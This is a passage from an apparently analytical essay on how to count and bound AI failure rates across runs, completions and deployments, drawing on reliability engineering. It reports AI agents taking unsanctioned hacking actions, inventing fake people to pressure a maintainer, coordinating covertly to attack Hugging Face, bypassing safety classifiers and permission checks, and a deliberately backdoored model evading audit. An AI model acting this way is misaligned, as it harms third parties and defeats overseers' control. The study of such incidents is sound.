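This works only if runs of the same task are independent given the task, difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones, and a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. METR's data cannot confirm the last of these assumptions. To get an estimate from the formula, Zhao also assumes that the success curve has METR's log-logistic form.

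Under these assumptions, METR's data contains no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the evidence points to a rising hazard. A shared technical fault could make runs that METR launched together fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore checked pairs of runs from different batches, and the result for the five models still held.

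The newer release is less clear. Only five of its ten strongest models allow the comparison between batches, and three of those five point to a rising hazard. For some tasks METR had timed humans, and for others it relied on an expert's estimate. When Zhao analysed the two groups separately, neither showed a clear rise for any of the strongest models. (The groups are also smaller, which makes any effect harder to detect.)

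Even a real rise could occur either because errors pile up during a run or because ten-hour tasks are more than ten times as difficult for an agent as one-hour tasks. An evaluator would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell which. Until somebody does, a developer has no good reason to assume that an agent becomes safer or more dangerous as a run goes on.

### Harmful actions do not end a run

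All of this concerns runs that fail at their task. An agent that does something harmful may still complete the task, and sometimes it succeeds because of the harmful action. A task success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with any rate of harmful actions.

LeCun's assumption that mistakes are final fits some harmful actions better than it fits coding errors. An agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger cannot get it back by noticing the mistake later. But the run continues, so the agent can take more harmful actions, and the expected number of harmful actions per run can be well above the share of runs with at least one.

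A more reliable agent can do more harm in total, even if each step is no more likely to be harmful, because its runs last longer. Suppose a complete run has 100 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action that doesn't stop the run and a 5% chance of an error that does. The average run then lasts about 20 steps, and 100 runs produce about two harmful actions. If the developer reduces the chance of a run-ending error to 0.5% per step, the average run lasts about 79 steps, and 100 runs produce about eight harmful actions.

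### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

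| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

The failure rate is 8.2% per run, or about one in 12. The rate per action would be far lower: if the runs had averaged 2,000 actions, 19 harmful actions would be about 0.004% of the total. Someone deciding whether to start another run under these conditions needs the rate per run, preferably for the model they plan to use, since no model's rate is close to 8.2%. The rate per action would be useful for designing a monitor that checks every action, because it shows how many harmless actions the monitor must let through for each one it should stop.

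AISI's numerator is a count of "distinct actions", so it depends on whether whoever compiles the list treats three fake identities as one action or three. The number of affected runs does not depend on this choice.

The runs were also not independent. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random over its 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The 17 actions were spread over nine runs, so no run can contain more than nine of them, and that line of activity must have continued from one run to another. AISI describes how this could happen. One agent left public messages on the developer platform GitHub, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts. Without the first of these runs, fewer of the others might have contained such actions.

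The 8.2% was also measured under very unusual conditions. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month had escaped from a sealed environment. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope, though some agents went beyond that scope even when they had everything they needed.

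Anthropic found a far lower rate in its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is one incident per 47,000 runs. AISI's rate of one affected run in 12 is almost 4,000 times higher.

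The models account for hardly any of this difference, since Mythos 5 was involved in both cases. Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI's 19 actions include unsuccessful attempts. More importantly, Anthropic's environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and an agent could reach a real organisation only where a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The other runs are in the denominator but could not have produced a break-in. If the connection had been open in 300 runs, for example, the rate among those runs would be 1%.

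### Fewer than 0.01% of completions

Developers also monitor the agents their own staff use. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or breaking permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents (additional agents that work for it) with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions".

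A completion is one output of the model, and an agent run usually contains many of them. Suppose every run has 200 completions and 0.01% of completions contain the behaviour. Then 10,000 runs have 2 million completions, of which 200 are affected. The number of affected runs can be anywhere from one (0.01%), if all 200 are in the same run, to 200 (2%), if each is in a different run. If the behaviour occurred independently in each completion, about 198 runs would be affected, almost the maximum.

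The true share of runs is probably somewhere in between, because getting around a permission check tends to take several attempts. With five affected completions per affected run, 0.4% of runs would be affected. Anthropic gives 0.01% as an upper limit, so the 2% is also an upper limit, and the share of runs could be lower than 0.01%.

Whether 0.01% is reassuring depends a good deal on this conversion. AISI's rate would also have been below 0.01% if its runs had averaged 2,000 completions and each of the 19 actions had taken just one completion. The 0.01% figure also includes only what the monitoring caught, and its denominator includes every completion in which the agent was writing ordinary code and had no permission check to get around.

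Anthropic used a different unit for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, reports that early versions took a disallowed action and then tried to conceal it in less than 0.001% of interactions. If an interaction is a single completion, this limit is ten times lower than the one for Mythos 5.1. If an interaction is a whole run of 200 completions, it is up to 2,000 times lower, because under the Mythos 5.1 limit as many as 2% of such runs could include the behaviour being measured. The two figures also describe different behaviour, so they cannot show whether the newer model is better or worse.

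Comparing two rates with the same unit can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Claude Opus 5 tried to circumvent classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. It calls this rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. The share of affected runs would be comparable only if the two models' runs were of similar length. If a new model can work through 1,000 completions on its own and its predecessor stopped at 200, the same rate per completion can mean up to five times as many affected runs.

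## From many runs to one deployment: failures with a shared cause

When a coding agent makes a mistake, it usually ruins only that run. But all the runs in a deployment-year share model weights (the numbers set by training), surrounding software and servers, and usually a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). One bad update can change how every copy behaves on the same afternoon. A *shared-cause failure* is a large number of failures with one such cause.

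This makes the conversion to a deployment-year less reliable than any conversion between smaller units. The expected number of failures is still correct, but the actual number in a given year, including whether there are any, depends on how failures cluster, and a developer has at most a few years of data from which to learn that.

### A thousand failures every year, or a million once

Suppose a system gives $10^{12}$ responses a year and fails on average once in a billion responses. The expected count is 1,000 failures a year.

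If failures are independent, almost every year has between 900 and 1,100 of them. Now suppose the system normally never fails, but each year has a 0.1% chance of a problem, such as a faulty update, that makes one response in a million fail for the whole year. Such a year has a million failures. The average failure rate is $0.001\times10^{-6}=10^{-9}$, as before.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
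|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per response | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| Expected count per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Years without any failure | practically none | 999 in 1,000 |
| Failures in a one-in-1,000 bad year | about 1,100 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability of at least one failure in a year | practically 100% | 0.1% |

These two systems have the same failure rate per response, so nobody can tell them apart from that rate alone, however precisely it is measured. A developer who had run the shared-cause system for ten years would have a 99% chance of never having seen a failure, and might well report a rate of zero.

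Which system is worse depends on the harm. A developer can hire people to deal with 1,000 scattered failures a year, but a million failures from one cause could overwhelm everyone who has to respond. But if the failure must never happen, the shared-cause system is much safer. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ assumes independence, so for that system it overstates the chance of at least one failure and doesn't show how many failures a bad year would bring.

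It takes very little correlation to get from one system to the other. If any two of $n$ responses in a year have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the yearly count is

$$np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent failures, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is about 32. In the shared-cause system, $\rho$ is only about one in a million, but multiplied by $10^{12}$ responses, it raises the standard deviation to about 32,000. An evaluator comparing a few thousand pairs of responses could not detect a correlation that small.

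### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a power plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. But a bad batch of fuel would stop both, and so might a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each.

In the *beta-factor model*, a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failure probability $q$ comes from causes that disable all the components together. The rest is independent. The probability that both generators fail is then

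$$\beta q+\left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, the chance that both generators fail is 51 in a million instead of one in a million. A third generator would hardly help, because the shared causes alone account for 50 in a million and would disable the third too.

The same reasoning applies when one AI model supervises another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that agents that rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents, provided their failures are independent. Independence is a strong assumption when the supervisor and the supervised agent are copies of one model.

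A shared cause seldom makes every response fail, so we have to change the model slightly to use it for a whole deployment. Engineers have a similar variant, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches every component and each fails with some probability. Let $c$ be the yearly chance that the shared cause occurs, and let $\beta$ be the share of the average failure rate $p$ that it accounts for. In a year when it occurs, it adds $n\beta p/c$ failures. The table uses the same $10^{12}$ responses and average of one failure per billion, with a $c$ of 0.1%.

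| $\beta$ | Failures in an ordinary year | Failures in a year with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 990 | 10,990 |
| 10% | 900 | 100,900 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

All four average 1,000 failures a year. The most awkward value for a developer is probably 1%. An ordinary year then has about 990 failures, and because the count varies by about 30 from year to year, nobody could distinguish that from 1,000. The developer would have good reason to think the failures were independent, and would be unprepared for a year with eleven times as many.

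### Updates to ChatGPT and Grok

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

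It is unclear how many responses were sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, but this is the number of people who used ChatGPT, not the number who received sycophantic answers.

All those responses went wrong because of one release, so the response is the wrong unit for estimating how often such failures happen. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, so an estimate of how often such an update goes wrong rests on about five observations, no matter how many responses the model gave. If each update had an independent 10% chance of needing to be withdrawn, a year with five updates would have a 41% chance of at least one withdrawal.

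The cause can also lie outside the model. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed code behind Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot on X. The change accidentally restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". An apology on Grok's account described the faulty code as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). An evaluator who had tested the same weights with the intended instructions might have found nothing wrong.

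No failure rate is available for Grok either. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites an outside observer, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, who pointed out that Grok had used one phrase hundreds of times. He added that this behaviour was not new, so the count is not limited to those 16 hours, and there is no total number of replies to divide it by.

A yearly average would almost completely hide such an episode. Sixteen hours is 0.18% of a year. If 1% of Grok's replies during those hours had been antisemitic and none at any other time, the rate for the year would have been about one in 55,000, assuming steady traffic. Someone using Grok during the episode would have faced about 550 times that risk per reply.

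Shared causes have one advantage for the developer, because removing the cause stops all the failures. In the example with $10^{12}$ responses a year, a fault that affects one response in a million produces a million failures if it lasts all year, but only about 1,800 if it lasts 16 hours. Developers can't stop independent failures this quickly, since restoring the previous day's version would also bring back its failures.

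### Seven hundred failures or one?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. Some of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service they all used, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack could be counted as a failure rate of 58% or as one event.

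| Denominator | Share that failed | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% | What does an agent do if it is already in the group when an attack begins? |
| About 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July | 58% | What share of everyone who used the board took part? |
| All agents launched, if there were 30,000 | 2.3% | What share of the agents in these tests took part? |
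| One series of tests | 100% | Did these tests lead to an attack? |

The 58% is the least useful of these figures because its denominator covers everyone who used the board over five days, including agents that had no chance to join the attack because their runs had ended before it began. The figure of over 90% is better for predicting what an agent will do in the same situation, although METR notes that some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

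None of the percentages can be used to predict what would happen if OpenAI ran the tests again, because the agents influenced one another. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent announced a breakthrough, the share quickly rose to over 90%. If 30,000 agents had each had an independent 2.3% chance of joining, a repeat would almost certainly produce between 600 and 800 attackers. But there might have been no attack without the board, and there might have been thousands of attackers if more agents had found it.

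Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board also ended their runs at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down. An analyst who treated the agents as independent might have counted this as hundreds of separate decisions to abandon the attack.

The 700 agents therefore count as one observation of how often tests like these lead to an attack. Still, that event does not appear to have been a freak accident. According to OpenAI, agents in training had already left each other messages on the same service in May. In early July, the company took a compromised version of the service offline. METR reports that the replacement started empty and that testing resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, and a few hours later an agent unaware of this started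 the board that became the main one.

The causes remained after the reset, so a second outbreak was likely. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. It also found that training had rewarded some models for using improvised channels. The most accurate summary is one incident with about 700 participants, under conditions that had produced similar behaviour before. Readers need both numbers to judge how large the incident was and how much evidence it provides.

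### Misbehaviour under a rare condition

Testing can miss a shared cause. Suppose a model misbehaves only under some condition that never occurs in its tests. Its measured failure rate would be zero even after a billion tests of the same kind. If the condition later arises for every copy at once, for instance because a company gives all its agents a new tool, they all start to misbehave in the same week.

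The timing of the failures depends on whether their trigger arises everywhere at once. If the trigger is an odd phrase that turns up in one conversation in a million, the failures are spread over the year, and the average rate predicts them well, although a small test would probably miss them. If the trigger is a new tool, a particular date or a major news event, the same number of failures would happen all at once.

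Anthropic distinguishes between coherent misalignment, in which a model has similar bad tendencies in most situations, and context-dependent misalignment, in which they appear only in some. It sees these as two ends of a scale, which one could measure roughly by the share of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous because the model could act on its best opportunities and pursue a plan across many conversations, but it is also easier to find. A model that misbehaves only in narrow circumstances may pass even adversarial tests because it really does behave well in them.

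As a test, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only once it had worked in several separate contexts with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, although audits had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Trial use by staff would not have revealed it either, because they did not use models this way at the time. Anthropic nevertheless thinks the condition could plausibly occur in real use.

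This experiment shows that a model can have a serious fault even if it never fails in testing. Anthropic introduced the fault deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such faults arise by accident. Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour once it occurred, which is reassuring for reversible damage. Anthropic also argues that misbehaviour with a narrow trigger is unlikely, though possible, to coincide with a good opportunity to do serious harm.

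### What keeps copies from failing together

The usual reply is that copies of a model get different prompts and tasks, which should make them behave differently even though their weights are identical.

The ExploitGym tests support this. Most of the agents never used the message board. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when they had longer to work.

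After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. But every copy in production has the same protection, so one mistake could remove it from all of them at once. Something like this happened to Grok when its instructions changed for everyone overnight.

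Staged release is supposed to catch what varied testing misses. Suppose a developer gives an update to 1% of users for one day. At $10^{12}$ responses a year, that is about 27 million responses, and a fault that affects one response in a million would cause about 27 failures. That many should be enough to stop the release if somebody is looking for that kind of failure.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Even with the right tests, a small trial cannot detect a failure caused by a condition that arises only after the full release.

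Another reply, from Anthropic, is that a copy would find it hard to spread a harmful plan, or the unusual text that triggers bad behaviour, without anyone noticing, because most of the available channels carry text that monitors or employees can read. If the plan or text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see it.

Three months after Anthropic published this argument, the agents at OpenAI sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the board began. The incident does not refute the argument, because Anthropic had limited its claim to deployments with safeguards like its own, and OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards it uses in production. But staff who detect a problem do not always stop the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already traced an alert to ExploitGym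 agents that were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Would different models fail separately?

A plant manager worried about shared causes of failure can buy generators from two manufacturers. Similarly, an organisation can use AI models from different developers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that share components such as training data.

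In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of such sharing on datasets from algorithmic fairness research. When decision systems shared training data, the same individuals were more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, and depended on how the researchers adapted the model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using models from two developers therefore gives less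 protection than it would if their errors were independent.

METR had to accept some of this risk in its own investigation. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and only six days at OpenAI, so it delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR's staff checked what they could by hand, but they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

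These studies measure whether models fail on the same questions or the same people, not how often copies of one deployed model fail at the same time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of $\beta$ for such a model. Engineers estimating it for generators can draw on records from many similar plants, but an AI developer has only a few updates to learn from, and each one changes the model.

Developers could start by publishing daily failure counts. If failures are independent and traffic is steady, the variance of these counts is about equal to their mean. A much larger variance would point to shared causes, or at least to changes in what users were asking. Williams and colleagues found drift within the life of a single ChatGPT model, which suggests that the variance would exceed the mean. But daily counts can reveal only shared causes that have already occurred.

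## How much testing a bound requires at each unit

Before release, a developer has only test results, and tests for the most serious failures usually find none. The developer then has to work out how high the rate of those failures could still be.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ independent units and none of them fails. If each unit fails with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean test unlikely, so the evaluator can rule out every $p$ for which the chance is below 5%. The highest value left is the solution of

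$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, after n responses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such responses, the bound is about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

In AISI's hacking challenge, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the five models' overall rate is about 7%. But each model had only about nine runs, and nine clean runs give a bound of 28%, which is higher than the 21% that AISI measured for Mythos 5. These results therefore don't show that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

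*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for drug trials in which researchers found no side effects, and also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. In AI testing, thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

The bound means that if $p$ were above $3/n$, a test like this would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below $3/n$. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small evaluations, uses confidence intervals of this kind but acknowledges that Bayesian probabilities are closer to how people already interpret such intervals.

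### Three hundred years of traffic

Suppose a developer wants the chance of any failure to stay below 1% in a year with $10^{12}$ independent responses. At such low rates the chance is approximately $np$, so $p$ has to be below $10^{-14}$. By the rule of three, showing that it is takes $3\times10^{14}$ responses without a single failure, or 300 years of traffic.

Choosing a larger unit doesn't reduce the work.

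| Unit | Units in a year | Highest acceptable $p$ | Failure-free units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | $10^{12}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $3\times10^{14}$ |
| Conversation of 20 responses | $5\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ | $1.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Deployment-year | 1 | 1% | about 300 |

All three rows describe the same amount of testing, because $1.5\times10^{13}$ conversations contain $3\times10^{14}$ responses. To show that the chance of any failure during a deployment is below $q$, a developer needs a failure-free test $3/q$ times as large as the deployment. For $q = 0.01$, a company that starts only 1,000 agent runs a year would need 300,000 test runs, which may be affordable.

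The target matters more than the unit. If the developer could tolerate 1,000 failures a year, $p$ would only have to be below one in a billion, and 3 billion clean responses would be enough. The deployment produces that many in a little over a day. (Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts needs much less data, but the forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare, risky kind of prompt.)

### Twenty thousand responses or three thousand

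The rule of three requires independent units, and an evaluator who counts the wrong unit will overstate the evidence. If an evaluator tests 1,000 conversations of 20 responses each, finds no failures, and treats the 20,000 responses as independent, the bound is 0.015% per response.

Now suppose that any two responses in the same conversation have a correlation of $r=0.3$. As over a whole deployment-year, this increases the variance of the number of failures. For a conversation of $m$ responses, the variance grows by a factor of

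$$1+(m-1)r$$

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Here it is $1+19\times0.3=6.7$. Dividing 20,000 by it gives an *effective sample size* of about 3,000, which raises the bound to 0.1%.

Longer conversations would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of conversations divided by $r$, so 1,000 conversations of any length provide no more information than about 3,300 independent responses.

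*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this matters on real benchmarks. Miller's *clustered standard error* includes the products of deviations from the average score, summed over every pair of questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error. If scores within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. The table gives Miller's results for Anthropic models. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

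| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Questions | Clustered error relative to ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 2,500 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the information. Both consist of questions about passages, so an evaluator has to measure this difference and can't infer it from the format.

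An evaluator can't measure $r$ from a test without failures, because when every score is the same, every deviation is zero, and so is Miller's standard error. The evaluator has to estimate $r$ from other data, such as a milder and more common failure in the same conversations. Dividing by the design effect is at least cautious, because as long as failures are rare, no pattern of clustering with the same $r$ makes a clean test more likely than it would be with 3,000 independent responses.

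An evaluator who knows nothing about $r$ can count conversations. If 1,000 independent conversations contain no failures, the failure rate per conversation is at most 0.3%. Because all the conversations are equally long, the rate per response is also at most 0.3%.

Clusters can also be nested, as when responses belong to conversations and conversations belong to users. A *hierarchical model* estimates the variation at each level. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's Gemini as a tutor, used hierarchical regressions because each expert had rated each system several times, and treating those ratings as independent would have exaggerated the certainty of the results. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates clustered errors for language model evaluations. It attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated answers to the same question, although Miller found it for different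 questions about the same passage. Repeated answers can also be correlated, but a factor found for one kind of cluster can't be assumed to apply to another.

The same problem affects attack tests. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, all 200 attack attempts failed in each of 13 scenarios out of 14. If they had also failed in the last scenario, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.1% per attempt, based on 2,800 attempts. But with only 14 scenarios, up to 19% of similar scenarios could still have been open to attack.

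### Flight control

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At ten inputs per second, this allows a failure probability of $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input. The chatbot in the example above gives so many responses that its limit per response is only about four times higher.

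If the software only just met the requirement, one copy would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. An AI developer can run far more copies, so time is less of a problem than money. Even at a hundredth of a cent per response, $3\times10^{14}$ responses would cost 30 billion dollars.

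Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If the software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. An AI system that makes one important decision a day might benefit similarly if someone can check the test decisions quickly. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

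Engineers could also try to fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Engineers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves the software less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that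 it didn't. Retraining a model after a failure carries the same risk, so the retrained model also needs another long run.

These targets are so strict because of the size of the fleet. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many such systems, they did not consider the requirement unreasonable.

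In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect. Cheaper computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, but longer tests made it more important to know whether the test environment and the program that checks the results were trustworthy. For AI, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in a million would produce 300 million false alarms in a test of $3\times10^{14}$ responses. Someone would have to review all of them before the developer could call the test clean.

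### 275 million miles

The obvious unit for autonomous cars is the mile. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

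Even a car much safer than human drivers would probably fail this test. If its death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. Demonstrating a bound takes the least testing when no failures occur, but a developer cannot count on that.

Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only putting a limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. The human injury rate is much higher, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. The cars and the unit are the same for deaths and injuries, and only the failure event differs. AI developers can similarly test for common, mild failures, but passing those tests doesn't bound the rate of catastrophic ones.

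### What a prior can add

An evaluator who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate should need less testing. In Bayesian inference, she expresses this expectation as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer who starts with almost no idea how reliable the software is. After a time $t_0$ without failures, the chance of a further time $t$ without failures is

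$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has just completed its first deployment-year without a failure therefore has an even chance of completing a second without one. To have a 99% chance of another clean year, it would need to have completed 99. The rule of three gives a larger figure, 300 years, because its bound has to hold with 95% confidence, whereas the Bayesian calculation averages over all values of $p$.

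A more optimistic prior would shorten the test, but few evaluators could defend a complete distribution, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than they intended. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the evaluator states only the beliefs she can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that $p$ is at most $10^{-15}$". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then uses whichever prior consistent with these beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

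Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that $p$ is at most $10^{-14}$, the limit for the chatbot. Let $\theta$ be her initial confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-15}$. The most pessimistic prior puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $10^{-15}$, where a clean test favours it least, and the rest just above $10^{-14}$, where a clean test does the least to rule it out. After $n$ clean responses, the odds that $p$ is within the limit are

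$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times e^{\,n\left(10^{-14}-10^{-15}\right)}$$

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1.

| Initial confidence that $p\le10^{-15}$ | Clean responses needed | Years of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.3\times10^{14}$ | 327 |
| 75% | $2.1\times10^{14}$ | 205 |
| 90% | $8.3\times10^{13}$ | 83 |
| 94% | $2.1\times10^{13}$ | 21 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An initial confidence of 50% does not make the test any shorter than the rule of three does. At 90% the test is still far too long, and at 95% the tester no longer needs one, because she already has the confidence she wanted the test to give her. A billion clean responses would raise an initial confidence of 90% by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. With this method, it is obvious that nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior.

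The 90% could come from the developer's record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 90% would take eight successes in eight releases. The releases would also have to be similar, and the developer would have to know that each one had met the target of $10^{-15}$, which would have required the same impossible test.

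*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It uses conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can account for doubts about independence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. For a failure that must never happen, this is more useful than a bound on $p$, because a developer needs to know the probability of completing a deployment-year without that failure.

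### The system changes during the year

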